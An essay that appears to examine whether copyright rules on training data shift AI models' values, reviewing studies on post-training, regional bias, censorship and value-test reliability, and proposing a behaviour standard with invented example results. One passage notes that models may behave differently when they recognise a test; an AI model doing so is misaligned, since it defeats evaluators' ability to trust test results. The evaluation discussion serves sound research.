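Preference optimisation with two popular datasets generally changed values less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differed in style and seldom in position. Their description of the resulting drift in values as minimal is too strong, because support on climate change rose by 27 points with one training method.

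The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimisation, a common training method, raised support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimisation, another common method, left it unchanged, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its earlier answers. Even with identical data, the choice of training method can matter far more than a five-point difference in the corpus.

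Fine-tuning shifted the values of both the Llama and Qwen models, even though they came from different companies and had different pretraining data. This suggests that shared post-training could bring the values of models from two regions closer together. However, Bhatia and colleagues left the separate effect of pretraining for future work. A newer study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), compares five post-training methods but doesn't score the base models either.

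In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from six pretraining and post-training datasets used for three families of open models. They then compared the positions in the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. On average, 5.4 per cent of pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5 per cent of post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio of left to right was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining data and reached 6.3 in the supervised fine-tuning data.

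In OLMo 3, the one model family with open data for every stage, the base model already leaned the same way as the finished one. Post-training strengthened those positions on most issues, apparently because the later data leaned the same way as the earlier data and was more one-sided.

Across the eight issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average (1 would be a perfect match). But the pretraining datasets correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model's answers would match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The correlation can't establish that the text caused the answers, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim that it does.

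The 0.96 figure is evidence against the regional claim. The corpora came from different developers with different filters, yet they leaned the same way on all eight issues. If the same political opinions appear all over the English-language web, removing some sites will seldom reverse the balance. Removing them can still change how one-sided the corpus is, since the strength of the lean varied between datasets on foreign and economic policy. However, none of the datasets was limited to permitted text, where the balance could be quite different.

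### Comparing these changes with a copyright rule

The table sets the experiments beside the change that opt-outs made in the Swiss study by Fan and colleagues.

| Change | Amount of text | Kind of text | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan training (Feng and colleagues) | All text in an added stage | One political side | No post-training |
| AI discussion removed (Tice and colleagues) | 9.3% removed | One subject | 4 points, down from 14 |
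| Good AI behaviour added (Tice and colleagues) | About 1% added | One subject, one message | 22 points, down from 36 |
| State-scripted news added (Waight and colleagues) | 6,400 articles | One subject, one message | More favourable almost 80% of the time |
| Opted-out sites removed (Fan and colleagues) | 8% removed | Many subjects | Values not measured |

The AI filter removed most of the corpus's text on one subject. Opt-outs removed nearly as much text overall, but they took a little from almost every subject and left in other sites that discussed the same things. The two largest effects after post-training came from adding text with a consistent message, which no mining rule does.

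By a rough calculation, a rule that lowered a view's share of the texts on a question from 60 to 55 per cent would have to remove about 19 per cent of the texts favouring the view, even if it removed none of the texts opposing it. If opt-outs remove 8 per cent of all texts on the question, and all of them favour the view, its share falls only to 56.5 per cent. The change is smaller if publishers on both sides opt out. For most questions in English, five percentage points is therefore a generous estimate of how much opt-outs would change a view's share of the corpus.

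Opt-outs could have more effect on a question that people discuss mainly in newspapers, or in a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. In such a language, a few independent publishers could shift the balance considerably by opting out. Post-training is also less likely to cover a given question there, because developers have fewer example conversations in the language. In any language, a rule that allows only openly licensed and out-of-copyright text would change the corpus more than opt-outs do.

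Small differences will be hard to detect. At the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power), a researcher would need about 1,500 independent answers from each model to detect a gap between 60 and 55 per cent. Detecting the 0.7-point gap that remains after a strong post-training shift would take about 11,000 answers from each model. The researcher would also have to train each model several times, since two runs on the same text could differ by more than 0.7 points.

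## Separating the effect of law from other regional causes

AI models from different parts of the world answer some political questions differently, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of copyright law. Their developers also work in different languages, write different principles for their models and hire different people to rate the answers. In China, the state also restricts what a model may say about politics. Comparing the finished models measures all of these influences together.

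### How existing models differ

Some early evidence comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which put ten questions from international values surveys to five models, all from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (added in an update). The answers place each model on a map with 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

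All five models leaned towards self-expression, but GPT-4o was more secular and GPT-4 Turbo more traditional, although the same company made both under the same copyright law. The instructions had a larger effect. When Tao and colleagues used one sentence to tell GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Such instructions brought the three newest models closer to 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but for Finland the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

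*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from several regions in late 2024. To avoid asking for opinions directly, the study had each model describe a public figure such as Edward Snowden, then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourable the writer seemed. The study covered 3,991 people in up to six languages and averaged the scores by political label, such as support for the EU or for free markets.

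Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But this comparison changes both the language and the developer.

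Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more highly than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups than Baidu's model was. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Buyl and colleagues wrote that they had not aimed to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little.

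Teuken, a German model, was an outlier when prompted in French or Spanish. Its developers had explicitly designed it to reflect European values, but someone who didn't know that could easily mistake its unusual views for an effect of European copyright law.

Newer models overlap across regions too. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some pairs of one Chinese and one foreign model were more alike than some pairs of two Chinese or two foreign models. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), DeepSeek showed as little acceptance of hierarchy as the American models, while Qwen's answers matched survey results for China.

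*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on ten questions about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and in English. America's Grok 3 and China's MiniMax M2 both scored five in Chinese and six in English. France's Mistral Large 3 scored four and three, close to the three and two of China's Qwen 2.5. With so few questions, a gap of one or two points means little. Still, European copyright law is an implausible explanation for a French model scoring like a Chinese one, and attributing a clearer regional pattern to law deserves the same scepticism.

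No known study compares the values of Japanese or Singaporean models with those of European ones. Such a study would be more useful than another comparison of China with the United States, because neither of those countries has a statutory mining exception and their rules on political speech differ sharply. Japan and Singapore generally let developers mine pages that European publishers can withhold, and neither has content rules for AI as sweeping as China's.

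The closest study, *RegioZH* (2026), covers a Mistral model and Singapore's SEA-LION v4, but it tests whether they understand regional Chinese words rather than their values. SEA-LION would also be a weak test of Singapore's law, because its developers built it on Google's Gemma 3, so Google had already chosen most of the text it learned from.

### The language of the prompt

A model can give different answers in two languages even though it has only one set of training data. Waight and colleagues tested this beyond China. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language, and put about 134 questions per country to four American models, in both that language and English. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones.

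An AI judge found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China than its English ones 72.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the figure was 84.0 per cent. Users in two countries can therefore get different political answers from the same model, even though the same law governed its training.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described invented disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. Mistral's chat model gave France log-odds of −1.46 in English, equivalent to choosing it about 19 per cent of the time, and +0.45 in French, or 61 per cent. The English figure is uncertain because the two permitted answers together received only 9 per cent of the model's probability. Still, a researcher who questioned a French model in French and a Japanese model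 in Japanese could easily mistake an effect of language for an effect of law.

### The languages in the corpus

Developers also train on different mixes of languages. Buyl and colleagues give the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may make up more of its corpus and affect it more. Training text in one language can also affect a model's answers in others. When Waight and colleagues trained a model further on scripted Chinese news, its answers also became more favourable to China's government in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean.

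Copyright rules can change this mix, but probably not by much. By a rough calculation, opt-outs lowered the English share of the data for the Swiss model Apertus only from 61 to 60 per cent. A company's choice of market affects the mix far more, since a model for Russian users needs a lot of Russian text whatever the copyright rules are.

A different mix of training data doesn't always produce a visible lean. Bladon and Bent describe the base version of Qwen 2.5 as trained mainly on Chinese text, yet in their English test it was roughly neutral towards China, with log-odds of −0.15. When they translated the disputes into Chinese, the base model moved only 0.13 in China's favour.

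### Developers' principles and raters

The chat version of Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China, with log-odds of +2.91. Post-training had raised the share of times it chose China from about 46 per cent to about 95 per cent. Bladon and Bent made the same comparison for seven pairs of base and chat models from American, French and Chinese companies. In six pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction they associated with its maker's region, with Chinese models becoming more favourable to China and Western models less favourable. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that became less favourable to China.

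This design is better than a comparison of finished models, because each pair shares one pretraining corpus. But seven coin tosses would split six to one or seven to zero one time in eight. The base models may also have leanings that this question format doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese models would probably differ most. Their title is also too strong, because post-training uses data.

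It is also unclear which part of post-training matters. A company may have written a principle about its own country, its raters may have preferred patriotic answers, or its example conversations may have contained opinions that nobody noticed. Tao and colleagues suggest that human ratings may have made GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular, but OpenAI hasn't published enough for anyone to check this.

Outsiders occasionally learn that a developer has deliberately changed a model's behaviour. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's software that had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. Choices like these could explain why Grok and Gemini differ under the same American law. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official Chinese texts, cites research in which models clustered more by alignment strategy than by the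 developer's nationality.

### China's rules on content

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they launch a public service. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 AI services registered by November 2025.

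In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

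The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. If weaker technology or a different corpus were the main reason for the refusals, Chinese models should have refused these questions about as often as the more sensitive ones. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one from before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the difference, and one early model is weak evidence, but the results fit censorship well.

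Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that comparing models by country of origin can't isolate the effect of regulation, because the models also differ in data, design and alignment choices. In their sample, the overall gap in political refusals depended on which models they included. They therefore kept the request the same and changed only the setting, from China to a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise peaceful rallies in support of the government, apparently because China's rules target collective action as well as criticism. Copyright law provides no reason to single out such rallies.

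China's rules can also affect what text a model is trained on. The Measures require lawful training data, and regulators have reported that the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources after a government campaign. Censorship would be at least as likely as copyright to explain a gap in Baichuan's training text.

### Why value tests are unreliable

Many studies of model values use survey questions written for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 such questions to five leading models and changed only the layout, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full wording. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

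Results also depend on which answers the model can choose from. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of 11 countries when they gave the model no neutral answer. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may still have a leaning, because post-training may have taught it to pick the neutral answer. A careful test would use both formats and report the results separately.

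Khan and colleagues also found that a model's answers on a few cultural dimensions poorly predicted its answers on others. If two models' answers differ on immigration, their answers on religion or family life therefore may not.

Instructing a model to be neutral doesn't remove its national preferences. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple prompts of this kind did little to reduce models' preference for particular national accounts of history. In Bladon and Bent's test, such an instruction lowered Qwen's log-odds for China from 3.09 to 1.37, which is still equivalent to choosing China about 80 per cent of the time.

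Layout is less of a problem if the two models share a training recipe, because it will probably affect both similarly. Reversing a list may shift the answers of models from different companies in opposite directions.

### A test that would isolate the law

To isolate the effect of copyright law, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in their training data. Both corpora would start from the same crawl, but the second would leave out the texts that the law removes, except those still available through licences or copies on other sites. The models would have the same size and design, train on the same number of tokens and go through identical post-training. The Swiss and Norwegian experiments came close to this design, but they mainly tested ability.

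Researchers also have to replace the missing tokens, probably by repeating other documents, and the repetition may affect the model too. As a control, they can create a third corpus by removing the same number of tokens at random in each language and filling the gap in the same way. If the model trained on this corpus shifts as much as the model trained under the rule, the cause is the lost volume or the changed mix of languages. If only the model trained under the rule shifts, the cause is the loss of the particular texts that publishers withheld.

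The researchers should question each model before and after post-training. They could also compare light and heavy post-training to see how much of any difference remains.

Suppose they want to detect a 2-point difference near 50 per cent, such as 51 against 49. At 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the number of independent questions each model has to answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

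The answers need to be independent. A researcher could write 490 questions in 20 wordings each and collect 9,800 answers, but a model will often answer all the wordings of one question alike. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, the 9,800 are equivalent to only about 930 independent answers, enough to reliably detect a gap of 6.5 points but not one of 2. The researcher needs fewer answers if both models answer the same questions and are compared question by question, because models made with the same recipe will usually agree.

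Asking more questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same corpus will differ a little if they start from different random weights or see the texts in a different order. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the mean scores for two corpora with k runs each has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/k). The table also gives the computing time, based on the roughly 20,000 GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for each model with 6.9 billion weights.

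| Runs per corpus | Standard error | Smallest difference found with 80% power | GPU-hours for two corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points | 40,000 |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 120,000 |
| 9 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 360,000 |

Two models trained on the same corpus, with one run each, would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Three runs each would still usually miss a real 2-point effect. Nine each are just enough if the researchers already know how much runs vary, and ten would be safer if they have to estimate that variation from the same runs.

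At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, nine runs on each of two corpora would cost about $900,000, and the control corpus would add about $450,000. The Norwegian experiment suggests that a public body could afford to train models of this size. Waight and colleagues call training many models from scratch prohibitively expensive, which is true of the largest models. The result might not hold for much larger models.

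A cheaper method is to train a finished model further, as Waight and colleagues did. They compared training on scripted Chinese news with training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and with training on a random sample of Chinese web text. This is a good way to separate the effect of the message from the effects of language and subject. But text added this late has extra influence, and the method can't show what happens when a text is missing, because the model may already have learned from it.

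Finding no difference would also be useful. With nine runs per corpus, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate were close to zero, the researchers could rule out an effect of 2 points for that rule, those languages and that recipe.

### Errors that would produce a false finding

Even a good design can show an effect of law that isn't there. These mistakes are the likeliest causes:

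- Dropping the questions a model doesn't answer. In the study by Shao and colleagues, Chinese models left 26 per cent of items without a valid answer and the others 7 per cent. Suppose two models would each say yes to 50 of 100 questions. One skips 20 of its noes and 6 of its yeses, and the other skips 4 and 3. They then appear to agree 59.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, a 9-point gap between models with the same views.
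- Misreading the format of an answer. Bladon and Bent scored models by the probability of "A" or "B" as the first token, but Yi often began with a bracket. Until they corrected for this, post-training seemed to have moved Yi towards China, when it had moved it away.
- Testing many topics and reporting the largest gap. With 20 independent topics and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64 per cent. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which would also stop them from choosing the wording after seeing the answers.
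- Translating the questions carelessly. Bladon and Bent used Claude to translate theirs, and warn that its phrasing could itself affect the models' answers.
- Leaving web search on. The answers may then reflect the pages a model has just fetched more than the texts it learned from.
- Adjusting post-training separately for each model. If engineers notice that one model is blunter and give it extra examples of tact, they have added a second difference between the two.
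- Removing more than the rule requires. If the filter for opted-out sites also drops every page that mentions robots.txt, the second corpus will lose much of its discussion of AI and copyright, and the model may answer questions about both differently.

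## Writing a common standard for models trained on different data

No published experiment has isolated the effect of copyright law on a model's values, so people drafting rules for models sold in many countries don't know how large that effect is. They can still write a behaviour standard, which sets the same requirements for how all models must or must not act, regardless of who trained them or on what data. The main decision is whether the standard should also cover the training data.

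### What existing standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, including assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. Its controls also cover the quality and origin of data. Certification applies to a company's procedures, so a company could be certified regardless of the advice its chatbot gives on a subject such as marriage.

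The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to regulating behaviour. It applies to the most capable models and asks companies to test them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies set their own limits for acceptable risk. The chapter suggests filtering training data as one way to make a model safer, while the separate copyright chapter covers how companies obtain texts. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market.

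Global bodies ask for less. The G7's Hiroshima principles of 2023 call for appropriate transparency about training datasets, to protect personal data and intellectual property. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI to summarise evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for governments, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. Neither has a mandate to set a test that models must pass. More may follow, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels is looking at a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

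*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful precedent for a drafter, a joint test by government AI institutes. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

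On average, human reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy they were worse in English. Both models are now old, and the institutes mostly ran each test once. They set no pass mark because their main aim was to learn how to test in many languages. They didn't need to know what data either model was trained on to run the tests.

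### Rules that companies write for themselves

Developers already specify how models should behave without reference to their training data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks rules by authority. The model must follow root rules, such as those against helping with catastrophic harm, whatever a user or business customer asks. Guidelines are defaults that can change with context, so the model may swear if a user asks it to play a realistic pirate.

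OpenAI revised its AI rulebook in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new sections cover social norms and that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The document therefore states aims, and a regulator would still have to test whether the models meet them.

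In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged. In the 2025 text, these include a promise that adapting OpenAI's own consumer products to a region should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, except for "legal compliance". A national law can therefore change even the firmer rules in that country, and an international standard will face the same pressure from governments.

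Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A common standard can cover both approaches by testing what the models do, such as whether both companies' models refuse to help a poisoner.

### Testing behaviour and nothing else

The simplest standard would judge a model only by its answers, as the joint test did. Rättzén considered a similar approach for copyright. Such a test treats Japanese and European models identically. It also catches harmful behaviour that comes from post-training or censorship, which a check of the corpus could miss, and it doesn't require developers to reveal trade secrets.

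But a test covers only the questions on it, and survey-style tests of values are unreliable. Developers can train a model to do well on known questions, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's revised rules address part of this problem by telling the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like an evaluation.

A model can also pass a test despite having a leaning that post-training has hidden and later training may bring back. A standard based only on behaviour should therefore require a new test after any substantial further training. Even then, developers won't learn from a failed test what to fix.

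### Requiring disclosure of the training data

The argument for disclosing training data is that it lets outsiders look for the causes of a model's biases as well as their effects. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, points out that people whose priorities differ from the developer's may find biases its own staff would miss. But he considers transparency necessary but insufficient for copyright, because it only helps people enforce existing law. It is also insufficient for values, because a list of sources doesn't establish what behaviour is acceptable.

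The EU has the most developed system. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. One of the form's stated purposes is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of the model's training data and protect linguistic and cultural diversity, so the Commission had something close to regional values in mind.

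The form asks for these details, among others:

- the amount of text, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- the languages covered and, if the information is readily available and relevant, regional or demographic features
- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3 per cent of all the public data used for that medium
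- the domains that supplied the most crawled content, up to the top 10 per cent of all domains crawled (small companies can list fewer)
- whether the company bought licences from rightsholders, and for which media, such as text or video
- the measures it took to respect opt-outs

Suppose two companies start with the same 5 trillion tokens, and one removes 8 per cent because of opt-outs, leaving 4.6 trillion. Both companies still tick the same box for size. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets, so a reader can't calculate what share of either corpus is news.

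The domain lists are more useful. A researcher could compare two companies' lists and see that a national newspaper appears on only one. But the other company may have licensed the newspaper's archive, and the form would show only that it had licensed some text, whether from 200 newspapers or a single cookery magazine. It could also have obtained the articles through Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, so the company has to name it but doesn't have to list the domains inside it.

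Regional models built on foreign weights create another gap. A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added and name the original model. If the original was on the EU market before August 2025, the summary of its training data isn't due until August 2027.

If a company filled in the template honestly, it would therefore show a large regional gap, such as when a corpus contains almost no Japanese or consists mostly of old books. But it would probably not show how much of a region's journalism was missing, which is what someone investigating opt-outs most needs to know.

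Early compliance was also poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Enforcement had not yet begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

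Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents out of 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 92.9 per cent for transparency, and Phi-4 did worst, with 33.3 per cent. These scores measure how well a company completed the form. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed data, got 94.7 per cent for usefulness, although the form requires very little information about such data. A model trained only on permitted data can therefore score highly even if its document tells readers almost nothing about whose work was used.

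A company can voluntarily disclose more than it has to. The developers of Bielik, a Polish model built on one of Mistral's, used an optional field to explain that the data came largely from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

A drafter could ask every company for a small table giving the number of tokens by language and type of source, before and after removing opted-out text. Apertus's developers have already published part of this, the share of text that opt-outs removed in English and in other languages. Companies that object because they want to keep the figures secret could give the table to regulators in confidence. Buick discusses a similar arrangement called gated access, in which a dataset's owner lets approved people inspect restricted parts of it.

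Even a perfect table would not let readers predict a model's behaviour. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on the most text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Disclosure is therefore more useful for explaining test results than as a substitute for testing.

### Harmonising the law or sharing texts

Governments could instead try to remove the legal difference. Kochetkov (2026) reports in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that Rättzén proposed changes to the copyright treaties, and that a 2025 study for the European Parliament called for harmonised opt-outs and fair licensing. If every country had the same rule, developers would have less reason to train abroad and publishers would need to learn only one system.

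Legal scholars disagree about how much countries' text and data mining laws differ. Kochetkov cites Sag and Yu, who in 2024 saw an emerging international equilibrium, and Carlini and colleagues, who in 2026 saw the EU and the United States on sharply divergent paths. The answer depends partly on which texts they compare, because the laws differ most on articles whose publishers have opted out. Closing that gap would require Japan and Singapore to restrict their developers or the EU to take away its publishers' right to opt out.

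Harmonising the law wouldn't make training corpora identical. Lawenda found that opt-out rates depend heavily on web platforms' default settings, and developers would still buy different licences.

A shared licensed corpus would supply the missing texts. A national library, for example, could license newspapers and books from many countries and let developers everywhere train on them, which would help poorer developers most. Norwegian publishers have already agreed to let their National Library use protected works in an experiment, and British collecting societies are developing a collective licence for AI training.

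The publishers most opposed to AI might still refuse. Someone would also have to choose which newspapers to include, and a mistake would affect every model trained on the collection. Shared texts are a good way to improve models in small languages, but an indirect way to align values, because developers would still add other texts and do their own post-training.

### A common minimum with regional variation above it

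Another approach is to require the same behaviour on a few serious matters and let models differ on the rest. Research on pluralistic alignment, which asks how AI can serve people with conflicting values, supports this view. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could do so. Suppose a user asks whether to give up a job to care for an ageing parent. The model could:

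- set out the range of reasonable answers people give
- answer from a particular standpoint when asked, such as a Confucian or a liberal one
- give each answer about as often as a chosen population would, so that if 60 per cent of people would stay with the parent, about 60 per cent of the model's answers recommend it

Setting out the range of views would reduce regional differences, because a Japanese model and a French model could list the same considerations. But a list is less helpful to someone who wants a recommendation. Letting users choose the standpoint can work well, as Tao and colleagues found with GPT-4o, but most people won't choose one, so the default still matters.

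Matching a population's views respects regional differences most directly but carries the greatest risk for minorities. Levendowski's teenager who wonders whether she is queer may live where most people disapprove of being queer, and a model that matches their views would usually give her a disapproving answer. The common minimum would have to protect her, for instance by forbidding advice that puts her in danger.

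A minimum standard can also be too weak. Governments may agree only on rules that every model already follows, or insist on an exception for national law that removes the protection where people need it.

### Whose values would the minimum contain?

Critics can reasonably object that uniform values would impose one region's outlook. Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o's answers closest to Finland's and furthest from Jordan's. If the countries with the leading AI companies also write the standard, they could turn their own habits into an international requirement. Kochetkov summarises a similar criticism in research policy, that the Responsible Research and Innovation framework developed in north-western Europe and works poorly elsewhere.

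OpenAI has a related worry about its own role, explaining in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The best reply to objections to a common standard is that models aren't neutral without one. Developers already choose the defaults, and people in Jordan had no say in the defaults of the models they use. An agreed minimum could be much narrower than a company's rulebook, and a permitted range would keep any one country's average from becoming the target.

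This reply is convincing for poisoning, which every legal system forbids, but less so for politics. OpenAI's red lines forbid using its models to erode participation in civic processes, while the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested often refused to help organise even a pro-government rally. China is unlikely to accept a minimum that protects political participation, but a standard without that protection ignores one of the clearest measured regional differences. A drafter could put political participation in an optional annex, so that countries could disagree about it and still agree on poisons.

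How a model refuses can also differ by culture. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, whose speakers would consider them impolite. The standard should therefore score whether the model gave usable help, regardless of how politely it declined.

### An example clause

The following clause combines a minimum, a range and limited disclosure. All its numbers are invented.

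1. **Safety.** An independent tester gives the model 1,000 different requests for help with poisoning someone, in every language in which the developer offers it. In each language, the model must withhold usable help at least 970 times. If it fails, the developer may not offer it in that language until it passes.
2. **Contested question.** The tester describes 500 situations in which a person must choose between caring for a parent at home and keeping a job in another city. The model has to recommend one. It should favour the parent in 25 to 75 per cent of its answers.
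3. **Duty to investigate.** If the 95 per cent confidence interval for a result lies wholly outside the range, the developer must look for the cause and report to the regulator within 90 days. The report must include the table of tokens by language and type of source. The developer may keep offering the model in the meantime.

The tester has to check each language separately because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that safety training can weaken in other languages, especially those with little text available.

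The safety question also needs to have the same correct answer in every country. In the joint test, a prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* became invalid under Canadian law because Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, while in the UK it lasts until the end of 2035. A model that helped a user reprint the poem would be acting lawfully in Canada but infringing copyright in the UK.

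To reach a pass mark of 970 reliably, a model needs a true refusal rate somewhat above 97 per cent. A model that refuses exactly 97 per cent of such requests would pass slightly more than half the time, while one that refuses 98 per cent would pass about 99 per cent of the time.

The drafters could base the range on surveys. If the share of people who would put the parent first runs from 30 to 70 per cent across the participating countries, they might widen the range by five points at each end. This method suits questions on which every common answer is tolerable. It would be dangerous for a question such as whether to report a gay neighbour to the police, which the minimum should cover instead.

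### Judging two models under the clause

Models J and E are imaginary. Model J is trained in Japan on web text that includes newspapers that opted out of text and data mining. Model E is trained in Europe only on permitted text. The results below are also invented.

| Test | Requirement | Model J | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable help withheld, English | 970 of 1,000 | 988 | 985 |
| Usable help withheld, Japanese | 970 of 1,000 | 981 | 976 |
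| Usable help withheld, Telugu | 970 of 1,000 | 974 | 941 |
| Parent before job, English | 25–75% | 48% | 61% |
| Parent before job, Japanese | 25–75% | 57% | 66% |
| Parent before job, Telugu | 25–75% | 63% | 82% |

Model J passes everything. Model E fails the safety test in Telugu, so its developer has to withdraw it in that language but can still offer it in English and Japanese.

On the question about parents, the two models differ by 13 points in English. With 500 answers each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but both results are within the range, so the clause requires nothing further. The drafters chose to tolerate a difference of this size, whether copyright law or something else causes it. Model E's 82 per cent in Telugu has an interval of about 79 to 85 per cent, so its developer must investigate.

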